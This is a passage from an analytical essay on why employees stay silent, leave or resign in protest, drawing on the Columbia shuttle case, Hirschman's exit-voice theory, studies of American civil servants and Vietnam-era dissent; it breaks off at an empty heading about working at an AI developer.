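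The researchers describe on VoxDev how they surveyed 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors, randomly assigning them either to answer directly or to use a method that gave them deniability. With deniability, reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to about 6%, sexual harassment from 1.8% to nearly 7%, and threatening behaviour from 9.9% to about 14%. Building rapport with the workers did not increase reporting, and neither did removing information about which team they belonged to.

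A belief that complaining is futile probably doesn't explain the difference, because a complaint that might be random is, if anything, less likely to lead to action against a particular supervisor. Embarrassment may explain part of it, since deniability also helps people who are ashamed of what happened to them. Still, the random assignment makes this much better evidence than interviews for the claim that people hide real complaints when others could identify them.

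The experiment does not show that workers had learned to hide complaints by seeing a colleague punished. To measure that chilling effect, researchers would need to record how often employees spoke up before and after a visible dismissal, and compare the change with the change at similar workplaces where nobody was dismissed. The interviews show that some people learn to stay silent from what happens to others, but not how much of the silence in a typical organisation comes from this.

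### Rodney Rocha's unsent email

On 16 January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing at about 500 miles an hour. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, co-led the team that assessed the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* reconstructs what he and his managers did over the next two weeks.

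Rocha did speak up at first. On 19 January he emailed a manager to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, and got no answer. Two days later, on behalf of his team, he asked managers to get pictures of the wing from outside NASA, writing, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Other NASA staff had made similar requests, and some managers had already contacted the military. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers whether they had a formal requirement for pictures. When they said they did not, she stopped the effort without asking Rocha's team.

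When Rocha heard that there would be no pictures, he wrote another email, in which he called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and mentioned the NASA safety posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Rocha told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having already raised the issue, he would defer to management's judgement. He told Levin (2008), in *The Insider Who Knew*, that his finger had "hovered over the send key". His explanation closely matches the belief that an employee should never go over the boss's head. Fear probably played a part too, since he said of NASA after the accident that "we're not so scared anymore about emailing". Other members of his team told the Columbia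 Accident Investigation Board they had thought colleagues and managers might ridicule them if they pressed their concerns. None of these explanations involves NASA punishing an earlier critic, so the case is better evidence of the other causes of silence than of a chilling effect.

A sense of futility also contributed to Rocha's silence. The day after he wrote the email, a colleague in mission operations offered to request pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because the same managers would have to approve the request, and he doubted that his team could convince them without definitive data. But the team had misunderstood Ham's refusal, which was partly a response to other people's requests and which she had not intended as a final answer to theirs. In the rule's terms, p may have been higher than Rocha thought. It may still have been low, because Ham had also argued that nothing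 could be done even if pictures showed damage.

The managers had reversed the burden of proof, which made speaking up more likely to be futile. They would seek pictures only if the engineers could show a "mandatory need", but the engineers needed pictures to show how bad the damage was. The team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation on 24 January, but dropped the idea.

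It is uncertain whether sending the email would have saved anyone, and Rocha (2011) writes in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* that probably nobody will ever know whether the loss could have been prevented. After the accident, NASA gave engineers several new ways to object, including anonymous forms at meetings and an appeal to the head of the agency. Eight years later, Rocha warned that managers listen to everything just after an accident but that this "wanes as time passes". He wrote that they no longer invited dissent as strongly.

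### Deference to better-informed colleagues

Silence is often reasonable. A junior engineer who is worried about a wing may know less than the specialist who thinks it is safe, and an organisation in which everyone pursued every doubt would get little done. If most silence is deference of this kind, ending it would not improve accountability.

The Columbia case partly supports this objection. On 26 January Rocha spoke to two Boeing analysts who were confident in their results. He became more comfortable and told his managers himself that the last case his team had studied posed no safety problem. Robert Daugherty, another NASA engineer, had exchanged alarming emails about what might happen if the shuttle landed with damaged wheels. He later said he had "certainly believed that everything was going to be perfectly fine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Worker Says E-Mails Misinterpreted*.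 People who read such emails after a disaster tend to see more certainty in them than the writers felt.

But deference is sensible only if the other person is better informed. No manager in Columbia's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph. The expert they relied on knew about the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but not about the carbon panels on the front of the wing, where the fatal damage was. The engineers' analysis was weak because they had no pictures and used software designed for much smaller debris. The engineers deferred to managers about the pictures, and the managers relied on the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle was safe. NASA's most senior safety official also deferred to the managers.

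In any group, people can mistake each other's silence for approval. Suppose ten engineers each have a doubt about a design, and each assumes the other nine are silent because they have checked it and found nothing wrong. Each believes that nine colleagues have judged the design safe, when none of them has.

One way to tell deference from suppressed disagreement is to compare what people say in private with what they say to their managers. Rocha's unsent email was much harsher than anything he sent, so on 22 January he was going along with a decision he thought was wrong. By 27 January he and several colleagues agreed that there was no safety problem, but most of the structural engineers at his centre still wanted the pictures.

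Deference cannot explain the results from Bangladesh, because a worker knows better than anyone else whether her supervisor has hit her. It explains silence about technical risks much better, because an employee can honestly doubt her own judgement about them. Milliken and colleagues asked interviewees about occasions when they had felt unable to speak, so the interviews cannot show how common deference is. An employee who had been persuaded that her worry was mistaken would have had little reason to mention it.

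## Why the most concerned employees leave first

Employees who object to what their organisation is doing can also leave. If many do, and the most concerned are the most likely to go, the organisation can lose its critics without punishing anyone. Its managers may not notice, because people leave every organisation for many reasons.

### Hirschman's theory of exit and voice

Hirschman's theory grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railways. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he asked why the railways served their customers so badly when competition from trucks for long-distance freight should have forced them to improve. He argued that the shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. The railways kept the customers who put up with bad service, and the lost revenue put little pressure on them because the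 government covered it.

When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who were barely willing to buy the product. Hirschman thought that when quality falls, the first to leave may be those who valued the product most, because they mind the decline more and will pay extra for something better. The same is true of an engineer who accepted a lower salary to work for a company that tests its products carefully. When the company cuts the testing, she loses more than her colleagues, so she has the most reason both to complain and to leave.

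A concerned employee will leave only if she has somewhere better to go. Hirschman illustrated this with schools. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education may move their children to a private school, but if the best private school in the area declines, such parents have no better option, so they stay longer and fight to improve it. By this reasoning, the tendency for the most concerned employees to leave first should be weakest at the most careful company in an industry, even if its standards are slipping, because its critics would think every other employer worse.

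In Hirschman's account, loyalty also delays exit, because a loyal member stays in the hope that she or somebody else can put things right. This gives voice time to work. She may still threaten to leave, and managers have more reason to listen to a critic who could resign tomorrow than to one with no other job to go to, but she loses that leverage once she resigns. Voice therefore works best when leaving is possible but not too easy.

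The best-known tests of the theory concern customers. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) used tweets to large American airlines to test whether passengers complain more in markets where a few airlines dominate. The results support Hirschman's view that people use voice more when exit is harder. However, a passenger risks almost nothing by tweeting, while an employee who complains may lose her job.

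Hirschman's scheme also leaves out some responses. Encyclopedia.com's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* objects that he treated loyalty mainly as a restraint on exit and voice, and that people also respond to decline in other ways. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, added neglect, which means staying but putting in less effort. In their theory, an employee's response depends on how satisfied she was with the job, how much she has invested in it and how good her alternatives are. Through neglect, an organisation could lose a critic's objections while she still works there.

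### Why members of an organisation become alike

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that the people in an organisation determine how it behaves, and that they grow more alike over time. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise his account as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations hire people who resemble existing staff, and those who do not fit in leave.

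Schneider's account covers hiring as well as leaving, which matters because the obvious way to replace critics who leave is to recruit new ones. Someone who worries about oil spills may never apply to an oil company. If she does, the interviewers may prefer a more enthusiastic candidate. If they hire her, she may leave once she finds that nobody shares her worry. The company would then have few critics even if none of its existing staff had resigned over its conduct.

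But Schneider's theory predicts that staff will become more alike, not that they will become less concerned. A food safety charity might attract and hire people who worry, while everyone else gets bored and leaves. Whether the cycle leaves an organisation with fewer critics or more depends on what its founders and early staff were like.

An early test found little support for the first stage. Bretz, Ash and Dreher's *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had offers from the same two organisations and accepted different ones. The two groups differed in need for achievement but in none of the other psychological needs measured. The study did not measure moral concern, which might influence people's choice of employer much more than need for achievement does.

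Many American law students who would once have eagerly taken a job in the federal government are now looking elsewhere because they are wary of the Trump administration, according to teachers and students quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sees striking exodus of legal talent* (2026). These are impressions rather than counts of applications, but they suggest that an organisation can lose potential critics before it interviews them.

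Departures may also cause further departures. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares a group to a cloud of trapped atoms. Only the fastest atoms escape, and each takes more than an average share of the energy with it, so the atoms left behind are colder. Similarly, when something discredits a group's beliefs, the more sceptical members leave first. Without their moderating influence, the remaining members argue only with people who are at least fairly committed.

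One of Yudkowsky's examples is the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand. When members learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many followed him into a less strict version of her philosophy. The firmest believers stayed with Rand, perhaps along with some undecided people who from then on heard only one side. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why the institute that carries on her work is reportedly more fanatical than the original group.

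The usual explanation for such cases is that each member becomes more fanatical, because people who have given up a lot for a belief find it painful to admit they were wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a group can become more extreme even if no member changes their mind. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by questioning the same people before and after the shock, but Yudkowsky offers only anecdotes. He also acknowledges an advantage of narrowing a group. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that a science makes real progress only when its members share assumptions and a technical language that shut outsiders out.

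### A model with ten employees

A simple model shows how much an organisation could change if its most concerned employees leave first. Ten employees have concern scores from 1 to 10, where 10 means the organisation's conduct troubles them greatly. Anyone who scores more than 3 points above the group's average leaves.

1. The average is 5.5, so anyone above 8.5 leaves. Employees 9 and 10 go.
2. The average of the remaining eight is 4.5, so anyone above 7.5 leaves. Employee 8 goes, although she would have stayed if the first two had.
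3. The average of the remaining seven is 4. Employee 7 is exactly 3 points above it, which is not enough to make her leave, so the process stops.

The organisation then hires three people who each score 5.5, the original average. This raises the average to 4.45, restoring only 0.45 of the 1.5 points lost. To restore the rest, the recruits would have to average 9, like the unusually concerned employees they replaced. If they resembled the employees who had stayed, as Schneider would predict, they would score 4 and the average would stay at 4.

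The average also understates the loss. If only employees who score 8 or more are willing to challenge a manager, the organisation has gone from three such people to none.

These results depend heavily on the rule for leaving. If scores run from 1 to n and people tolerate a gap of t points from the average, the highest scorer is (n − 1)/2 points above the average. Departures therefore stop once n falls to 2t + 1, which is 7 when t is 3. If leaving becomes easier and t falls to 2, half the staff leave and the average drops to 3. If leaving becomes harder and t rises to 5, everyone stays.

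| Rule for leaving | Who leaves | Average of those who stay | Employees scoring 8 or more who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 points above average | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 3 | 0 |
| More than 3 points above average | 8, 9 and 10 | 4 | 0 |
| More than 4 points above average | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| More than 5 points above average | Nobody | 5.5 | 3 |
| More than 3 points above or below average | 1, 2, 9 and 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
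| Three people at random | Anyone | 5.5, typically | About 2 |

In the last row, employees leave for reasons unrelated to their concern, perhaps because a partner gets a job in another city. The organisation loses some critics, but recruits who score 5.5 restore the average. The row above is closer to Schneider's theory, in which misfits of every kind leave. The average does not change because the least concerned employees leave too, but the organisation still loses two of the three people willing to challenge a manager.

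The costly-exit rows may overstate accountability. When critics cannot afford to leave, managers don't have to worry about losing them, so an organisation could keep all three of its most concerned employees and ignore them.

The model also assumes that concern never changes. In reality, employee 7 might come to agree with her calmer colleagues, which would lower the average further. Or the resignations might alarm her into asking the questions that employees 9 and 10 used to ask.

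### American civil servants after elections

The American civil service is useful for studying selective exit because elections regularly give its staff new leaders whose policies some of them dislike. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) analysed the careers of more than three million federal employees between 1988 and 2011. They excluded the defence departments and political appointees, who normally leave when the president does.

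Experts had rated each agency as liberal, conservative or neither. Bolton and colleagues called an agency mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democratic one. They estimated whether employees of mismatched agencies were more likely to leave, adjusting for age, education, occupation, length of service and local unemployment.

Senior executives, the roughly 7,000 career managers just below the political appointees, did leave more often when a new president took office. In a typical year 7.7% of them left, compared with 9.3% in a new president's first year, or about 110 more people. Working in a mismatched agency raised their chance of leaving by an average of 0.5 percentage points a year. The effect peaked at 1.7 points in a president's third year and was gone by the fourth.

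Several political conditions together had a larger effect:

| Circumstances over three years | Senior executives estimated to leave |
|---|---|
| No new president, a matched agency and a high presidential priority | 19.75% |
| The same, but with a new president | 21.16% |
| The same, but also in a mismatched agency | 23.98% |
| The same, but also a low presidential priority | 25.85% |

Turnover was therefore almost a third higher in the most hostile conditions than in the most comfortable ones. Yet even in the most hostile conditions, about 74% of senior executives stayed for three years. Among lower-ranking staff, mismatch increased the yearly departure rate by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Staff in the grades just below the senior executives were less likely to leave in a new president's first year, probably because the departures above them created chances of promotion.

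These results are consistent with selective exit among people close to the decisions, but they do not prove it. Bolton and colleagues had data on each agency's political outlook but not each employee's, so they could not check whether the people who disagreed most were the ones who left. Some executives may also have left because the new appointees shut them out of decisions. The pattern reversed in a president's second term, when senior executives in mismatched agencies were less likely to leave than others. Bolton and colleagues suggest that people who could work with the administration may have replaced those who left, as Schneider's theory predicts, or that appointees may have learned to trust their career staff.

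*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023), which uses data on individuals, gives less support to the premise that the most concerned employees leave first. It matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify which employees belonged to the president's party. Political appointees came and went with elections, but the civil service showed no such cycle. At any time, a sizeable share of civil servants were working under leaders they disagreed with politically.

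However, when officials in charge of government contracts stayed on under a new president with whom they were politically misaligned, cost overruns on their contracts were 8% higher than the average overrun. Spenkuch and colleagues think these officials had lost motivation. That looks more like Rusbult's neglect than exit or voice, and demoralised officials do little to hold others to account.

The two studies are compatible if politics mainly drives out people at the very top, who are too few to affect the figures for the whole civil service. Their departures would still matter, since senior executives see the most and have the easiest access to the people in charge.

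### The federal workforce since 2025

The second Trump administration put far more pressure on civil servants than earlier transitions had. From January 2025, it froze hiring, weakened job protections, ended remote work and offered paid leave to people who agreed to resign. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 348,219 people left federal employment in 2025, 80.8% more than the year before, while 116,912 joined.

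Whether departures were selective depends on who left, not on how many left, because a layoff can remove loyal and critical staff alike, and a resignation offer appeals to people who were about to retire. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) used a quarterly Gallup survey to compare federal employees with state and local government employees, whom the changes did not affect. The survey ran from 2022 to early 2026 and questioned many of the same people repeatedly.

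By the second quarter of 2025, federal employees' job satisfaction had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. It fell by about 0.5 standard deviations among Democrats and independents but hardly changed among Republicans. The share of federal employees looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points early in the year, but the difference then faded.

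Fenizia and Makridis found no sign that the share of Democrats and independents in the federal workforce fell, as it should have if the unhappiest people had left. Because they followed individuals, they could also tell that satisfaction fell because the same people had become less satisfied, not because different people were answering. In the terms of the ten-employee model, some of the staff became much more concerned, but few of them seem to have reached the point of leaving.

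This is the most direct evidence against the premise, but it has an important gap. Fenizia and Makridis warn that their test would miss people who stopped working, or who left both federal and state employment. It might therefore miss a Democratic lawyer who resigned to join a charity, which is the sort of move an objector would make. Their personnel records show a stable mix of ages, education and occupations, but don't cover employees' opinions.

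Lawyers may be an exception to the general pattern. More than 10,000 had left the federal government by March 2026, about one in five of those employed at the end of 2024, and they left at a faster rate than other staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes this to normal turnover, staffing cuts and resignations by people who objected to the administration's policies, but nobody has established how many left for each reason. Lawyers can find other work more easily than many officials can, and they may have to defend a policy in court under their own name, so selective exit is more plausible among them than among accounts clerks, for example.

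Departures among interviewed civil servants are hard to interpret because many employees leave anyway. Researchers interviewed federal employees during Trump's first term for the book *The Loyalty Trap*, and more than a quarter eventually left the government, according to Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus*. But Bolton and colleagues found that an average of 6.2% of federal employees left each year between 1988 and 2011. At that rate, about 23% of any group would leave within four years, whatever they thought of the president. Among senior executives, whose average rate was 8%, about 28% would leave.

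All of these studies measure political disagreement, not whether employees believe their employer is doing wrong. A Democrat may dislike a Republican tax policy and still think it proper to carry it out. An employee who believes her agency is breaking the law has a stronger reason to resign, but also a stronger reason to stay and report it, so we cannot tell from party membership whether she would leave or stay.

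### When speaking up comes before leaving

If critics leave because nobody acts on what they say, speaking up should lead to departures in some workplaces but not in others. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, tested this in 136 restaurants, using information from several sources at two points in time. They measured how much each restaurant's employees spoke up, how many left, and three characteristics of the managers: whether the management team was open to change, whether the manager took part in decisions, and whether the manager could obtain the organisation's resources.

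Restaurants whose staff spoke up more had higher turnover where each of these was low, and lower turnover where each was high. Sympathy from a manager was therefore not enough, since a manager with no budget and no influence cannot fix a broken freezer. Employees who raise problems with such a manager learn for certain that speaking up is futile, while those who never tried can still hope that it would work.

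Selective exit may therefore be largely within an organisation's control. In the ten-employee model, a manager who responded to complaints would increase the gap that people tolerate without making it harder for them to leave. *Voice More and Stay Longer* (2016), a paper on ethical leadership, cites several earlier studies in which employees who could air their concerns were less likely to quit.

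McClean and colleagues compared whole restaurants, so they could not say whether the people who complained were the ones who left. In a badly run restaurant, long-serving cooks might complain while the waiters quit. Restaurant staff also change jobs often, so the same complaints might lead to fewer departures in an industry where finding another job is difficult.

The employees who leave may no longer be the most vocal by the time they go. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting Before Leaving*, found that employees detach mentally from an organisation before they leave it, and that detached employees speak up less. An employee might object strongly in January, give up in March and resign in September. A colleague who looked only at her last six months would not know that the organisation had lost a critic. The organisation lost her criticism in March, and persuading her to stay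 in September would not have brought it back.

This also makes selective exit hard to study. Researchers who measure concern shortly before people resign may find that leavers were no more troubled than anyone else, because those who had cared most had already stopped caring. Ideally, researchers would measure concern when employees join and follow the same employees until they leave.

### Pay and the cost of leaving

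People may leave mainly for better pay, not because of how the organisation behaves. A study of American trucking companies gives this objection some support. In *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, Delery, Gupta and colleagues tested a theory, based on Hirschman's, that unions reduce quitting by giving workers a voice. Drivers at unionised companies quit less often, and those companies had stronger arrangements for hearing complaints, but they also paid better. Once the researchers took pay and benefits into account, the link between unions and quitting was no longer significant, and the complaint arrangements explained no further differences in quitting.

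Anyone who ignored pay would have mistakenly credited voice with keeping the drivers. The finding does not rule out selective exit, however, because the researchers compared companies' quit rates, not the opinions of the people who quit. A formal complaints procedure may also achieve little if managers ignore it.

The job market also affects who can act on their concerns. Bolton and colleagues found that when local unemployment was one percentage point higher, senior executives' yearly chance of leaving was 0.3 percentage points lower. By that estimate, a five-point rise in unemployment would lower their chance of leaving by about as much as the arrival of a new president raises it. For employees with scarce skills, the job market is always strong, so selective exit should be more common among them.

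Employees can also leave because of pay and concern together. Suppose another firm offers two engineers 10% more pay. The one who is content with her employer declines because she likes her team, while the one who is worried about safety accepts. If asked in a survey for her main reason for leaving, the second engineer could truthfully say it was the money. Her answer would not show that concern led her to accept an offer her colleague declined.

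### What leavers do next

Some former employees keep criticising the organisation from outside, where it can no longer fire them, and their exit weakens accountability less. Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026) reports that some former civil servants who had spent their careers in nonpartisan jobs are now running for office. Resigning in protest is another way of turning exit into voice.

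Former employees can also strengthen organisations that check the one they left. Many of the lawyers who left the federal government have gone to work for Democratic state attorneys general, or for nonprofit groups that are challenging the administration's policies in court. Colorado's attorney general alone hired 22 in a year. By leaving, these lawyers probably increased the pressure on their former employer, since they understand how federal agencies build a case and can now argue against them.

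A company's critics may also move to a more careful competitor. Suppose employees 8, 9 and 10 from the model join a rival firm whose ten employees all score 7. The rival's average rises to about 7.5, while the first firm's falls from 5.5 to 4. The industry has as many concerned employees as before, but they are less evenly spread. If customers prefer the careful firm, it may take business from the other, and the public gains. But if the danger comes from whichever firm is the most reckless, as it might with chemical plants, the public is worse off, because the critics have left the more reckless firm.

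Leavers' knowledge also goes out of date. A lawyer who resigned in March can describe the decisions made up to then, but not the memo her former colleagues received in April. She can contradict the organisation's account of those earlier decisions, which may be enough for a court case about them. But to stop a bad decision before it takes effect, somebody still inside has to notice it and object.

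It is unclear how many leavers speak out. According to Axios, no data exist on where the more than 300,000 people who left the federal government have ended up, and many are unemployed or in worse-paid jobs. Leavers who run for office or sue the government are easier to find than, say, a former inspector who now sells insurance and has never mentioned what she saw.

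## Staying inside or resigning in protest

A critic who could leave may decide that she can do more good by staying. But she does little to check the organisation if her colleagues have learned to listen politely and carry on as before.

### The tolerated dissenter

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States became more deeply involved in the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968), he asks what became of the officials who had doubts. Senior generalists shut out many of the experts as the war became more sensitive. Other doubters remained part of the discussions, and their colleagues made them feel welcome, a process Thomson calls the "domestication of dissenters".

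Thomson's main example is George Ball, the undersecretary of state. Once Ball began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. As the war escalated, they asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson assumes that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good about having given the case against escalation a full hearing. Thomson admits that he was treated similarly. His boss at the White House called him "my favorite dove", which gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

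In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman used Thomson's account to argue that a dissenter with a recognised role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount what he says before he says it. Suppose an adviser opposes all ten proposals that reach a president, and two of them would be disastrous. The president cannot tell from the adviser's opposition alone which two to reject. He would have to study the adviser's reasons, and he is less likely to do that if he thinks he has heard them before. Hirschman added that an official who accepts the role of loyal dissenter gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

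The White House also used its doubters to calm critics outside the government. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, himself a doubter, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations about the war, including long meetings with Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

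It is hard to know how much Ball's role weakened him. Thomson concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Ball was also a less constant critic than the story suggests. He warned President Kennedy that the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, but according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007), he dissented no further under Kennedy. The American Conservative reports that in 1964–65 he waited several months before sending President Johnson a blunt memo that called the war unwinnable. Bad timing may therefore explain some of his failure.

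A devil's advocate also has a much better chance with a leader who has not yet made up his mind. In the Los Angeles Times' *Memoirs From a Veteran of the Foreign Policy Wars* (1993), Thomson recalls that Kennedy demanded a range of views before he decided, while Johnson could hardly bear dissent.

### Why critics put off leaving

Officials who disagree with a policy often stay quiet to protect their influence. Thomson calls this the "effectiveness" trap. An official lets one issue pass so that colleagues will listen to her on the next, and then she may do the same again. Each decision to stay quiet can be sensible by itself, but she may never use the influence she is protecting.

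Hirschman identified another reason to stay. A customer who stops buying a bad product escapes it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. If she believes the war would get worse without her, she can feel more obliged to stay as the government's conduct deteriorates.

The most concerned employees may not be the first to leave. An engineer who dislikes her company's careless testing may go early, while one who thinks only she can prevent a fatal accident may be the last to leave. The organisation would then keep its most worried critic, but she would be reluctant to threaten to resign.

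Some officials eventually resign. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021), a British diplomat describes ending her 33-year career because she believed the government wanted her to tell "half-truths" about Brexit. She had struggled with the decision for months.

### The replacement argument

Critics who stay often justify it by comparing themselves with whoever would take their place. The full argument has four premises:

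1. My successor would be less careful than I am.
2. I have real influence over what the organisation does.
3. Staying will not change my judgement.
4. My presence does not lend the organisation harmful legitimacy.

Therefore I will do more good by staying than by leaving.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany, rejected this reasoning. She held that in politics obedience is support, and that people who choose a lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests her view against the careers of two lawyers who stayed in the Nazi government. Helmuth James von Moltke, an opponent of the Nazis, advised military intelligence on international law and repeatedly argued against war crimes. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped Jews of their rights, but fought for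 clauses that reduced the number of people the laws covered.

Luban concludes that both men saved lives by staying and kept their moral judgement, so Arendt was wrong to rule this out. He does not claim they were typical. Their cases show that the replacement argument can succeed, but not how often it does.

To see what each premise requires, suppose Anna and Beth work at the same agency and have equal influence in meetings. Each will resign publicly if the agency hides test results from its regulator. Beth has told her superiors this, but Anna has told nobody.

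Suppose the managers gain 5 from hiding the results and lose 8 from a public resignation. Beth's managers leave the results alone because they expect her to resign if they hide them. Anna's managers do not expect her to resign, so they hide the results. When she does resign, they lose more than they gained, but Anna has lost her job and the regulator has already received false information.

If a resignation would lower the managers' payoff by only 3, they hide the results in both cases. Beth is then worse off than Anna, because her managers have time to transfer her or damage her reputation before she can speak. Ball gave this kind of reason for not resigning. According to The American Conservative, he said Johnson would have used leaks to discredit him at any hint of resignation.

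It is often plausible that someone who resigns in protest will be replaced by someone less careful. In January 2026, at least six leaders of the Justice Department unit that investigates police killings resigned in protest over a fatal shooting by an immigration officer, according to a list kept by the Revolving Door Project. Their successors will handle the next such case. But the prospect of a less careful successor also weakens Beth's threat to resign. If her managers would prefer someone less careful, her departure gives them what they want, and only the publicity hurts them.

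Anna's limit gives her no extra influence because nobody knows about it. Beth's does, but her managers also learn from it how far they can go, and they may do everything short of hiding the results.

Influence can also backfire. Erica Newland, a Justice Department lawyer in the first Trump administration, tried to make the president's orders less harmful by narrowing them. Clark (2021) recounts in *Should We Stay or Should We Go* how she came to believe that she and her colleagues had made orders such as the ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries easier for courts to accept. Suppose an order would do 100 units of harm and has a 30% chance of surviving in court. Its expected harm is then 30. If lawyers cut the harm to 60 but raise the chance of survival to 80%, the expected harm rises to 48, even though the order itself is less harmful.

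**Unchanged judgement.** Anna can move her limit without anyone noticing. She might decide that it is acceptable to delay the results, and later that it is acceptable to leave some out. Beth would find this more embarrassing. Luban suspects that speaking out helps people keep their judgement, because they have to rehearse their arguments and cannot easily back down. After the 2016 election, one commentator whom Clark cites advised officials to write down the lines they would not cross and remind themselves of them daily. This is sensible advice, because people whose standards have slipped are unlikely to notice.

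**No harmful legitimacy.** Outsiders cannot see either woman's limit, so both appear to support the agency. Moltke had the same problem. Friedrich Reck, a German diarist who loathed Hitler, accused him of providing cover for the regime, apparently without knowing about his work against war crimes. Beth's presence may also mislead her superiors' staff if they hear about her limit. They may assume that she would have resigned if anything were seriously wrong, when the managers have kept it from her.

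Beth's approach is therefore better if her resignation would harm the managers more than crossing the line would benefit them, and if she would find out that they had crossed it. Anna's is better if the managers would remove anyone who announced a limit. Neither approach works for someone who would not leave.

Allies can change the result. If five officials share Beth's limit and the managers would lose 3 from each resignation, the total loss of 15 is far more than the 5 they would gain. Clark thinks resignation threats are most powerful when several senior officials make them together. Luban argues that resistance from inside is futile without allies, or at least silent sympathisers, and that an official who has none should leave.

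*Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality* criticises Luban for concentrating too much on individuals. This matters because the replacement argument can be correct for each official and still lead to a bad result when they all act on it. A hundred officials may each be right that a worse person would take their job, and by staying they may keep running an agency that could not have survived if they had all left. Arendt believed the Nazi regime would have collapsed if its quiet opponents had merely stayed at home. Luban replies that very few people do, so an official has to decide knowing that most of her colleagues will stay.

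### What protest costs and achieves

The classic study of leaving in protest is *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck. They reviewed American cases from the twentieth century and concluded that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy" (quoted in Davis 2017, *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*). Davis infers that an official who wants another senior job in Washington should leave quietly and give a bland reason, such as health or family.

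Officials who opposed the Vietnam War mostly left quietly. Ball went in 1966 without revealing the full extent of his disagreement. Johnson moved Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had lost faith in the war, to the presidency of the World Bank. Thomson waited nine months after leaving before he criticised the policy in print. Staying and objecting was no safer for Paul Kattenburg, the State Department's leading expert on Vietnam, who was given a consular post in Guyana because he persisted.

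Weisband and Franck thought Britain treated officials who resigned in protest better than the United States did. Thomson suggests this is because a minister in a parliamentary system can return to the back benches. A British minister who resigns normally keeps a seat in Parliament, with a salary and a place to explain the decision, while an American cabinet secretary has no seat in Congress.

The British advantage has limits. Lord Randolph Churchill resigned from the cabinet in 1886 and never returned to high office, as Peplow (2016) notes in *Cabinet resignations*. The Institute for Government's *Absent resignations* describes a discussion whose message was to resign only in your thirties and not expect it to change anything. Civil servants have no seat in Parliament to return to. Participants in the discussion treated the Foreign Office lawyers who resigned over the Iraq War as a rare exception.

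Protest resignations have since become easier to find in the United States. Clark counted more than a hundred during Trump's first term, though she had no comparable list for earlier presidents. People seem more willing to resign in protest when they have little to lose. Only 55 of the people she counted held full-time government jobs, while most of the others sat on part-time advisory bodies and gave up much less. Just 21 of the 55 were civil servants. Clark's total also includes 23 Trump appointees who resigned after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when the president had two weeks left in office.

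CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* counted 72 officials who had publicly resigned during Trump's second term after being asked to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath. Even if all 72 had left in 2025, they would have been about one in 4,800 of the people who left federal employment that year. Most of those people had probably received no such request, so this ratio does not show how often people with a serious objection keep it to themselves.

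Public resignations sometimes help to change policy, but the Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Resign or Remain* (2024) says that this is rare. Several State Department officials resigned in the early 1990s over American inaction in Bosnia, and the paper says that they contributed to a later change. The resignations of three diplomats over the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and of another official over Afghanistan in 2009 had no effect.

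Staying has a mixed record too. In June 2017 six members of the presidential council on HIV/AIDS resigned in protest. Trump dismissed the remaining members six months later, so those who had hoped to do good from inside had only that long to try. Yet the intelligence official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment did not resign, but took his concerns to an inspector general through a procedure that Congress had created for the purpose. An official choosing between quiet influence and a public exit should therefore also consider whether someone outside her chain of command can act on a report.

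### Whether to work at an AI developer

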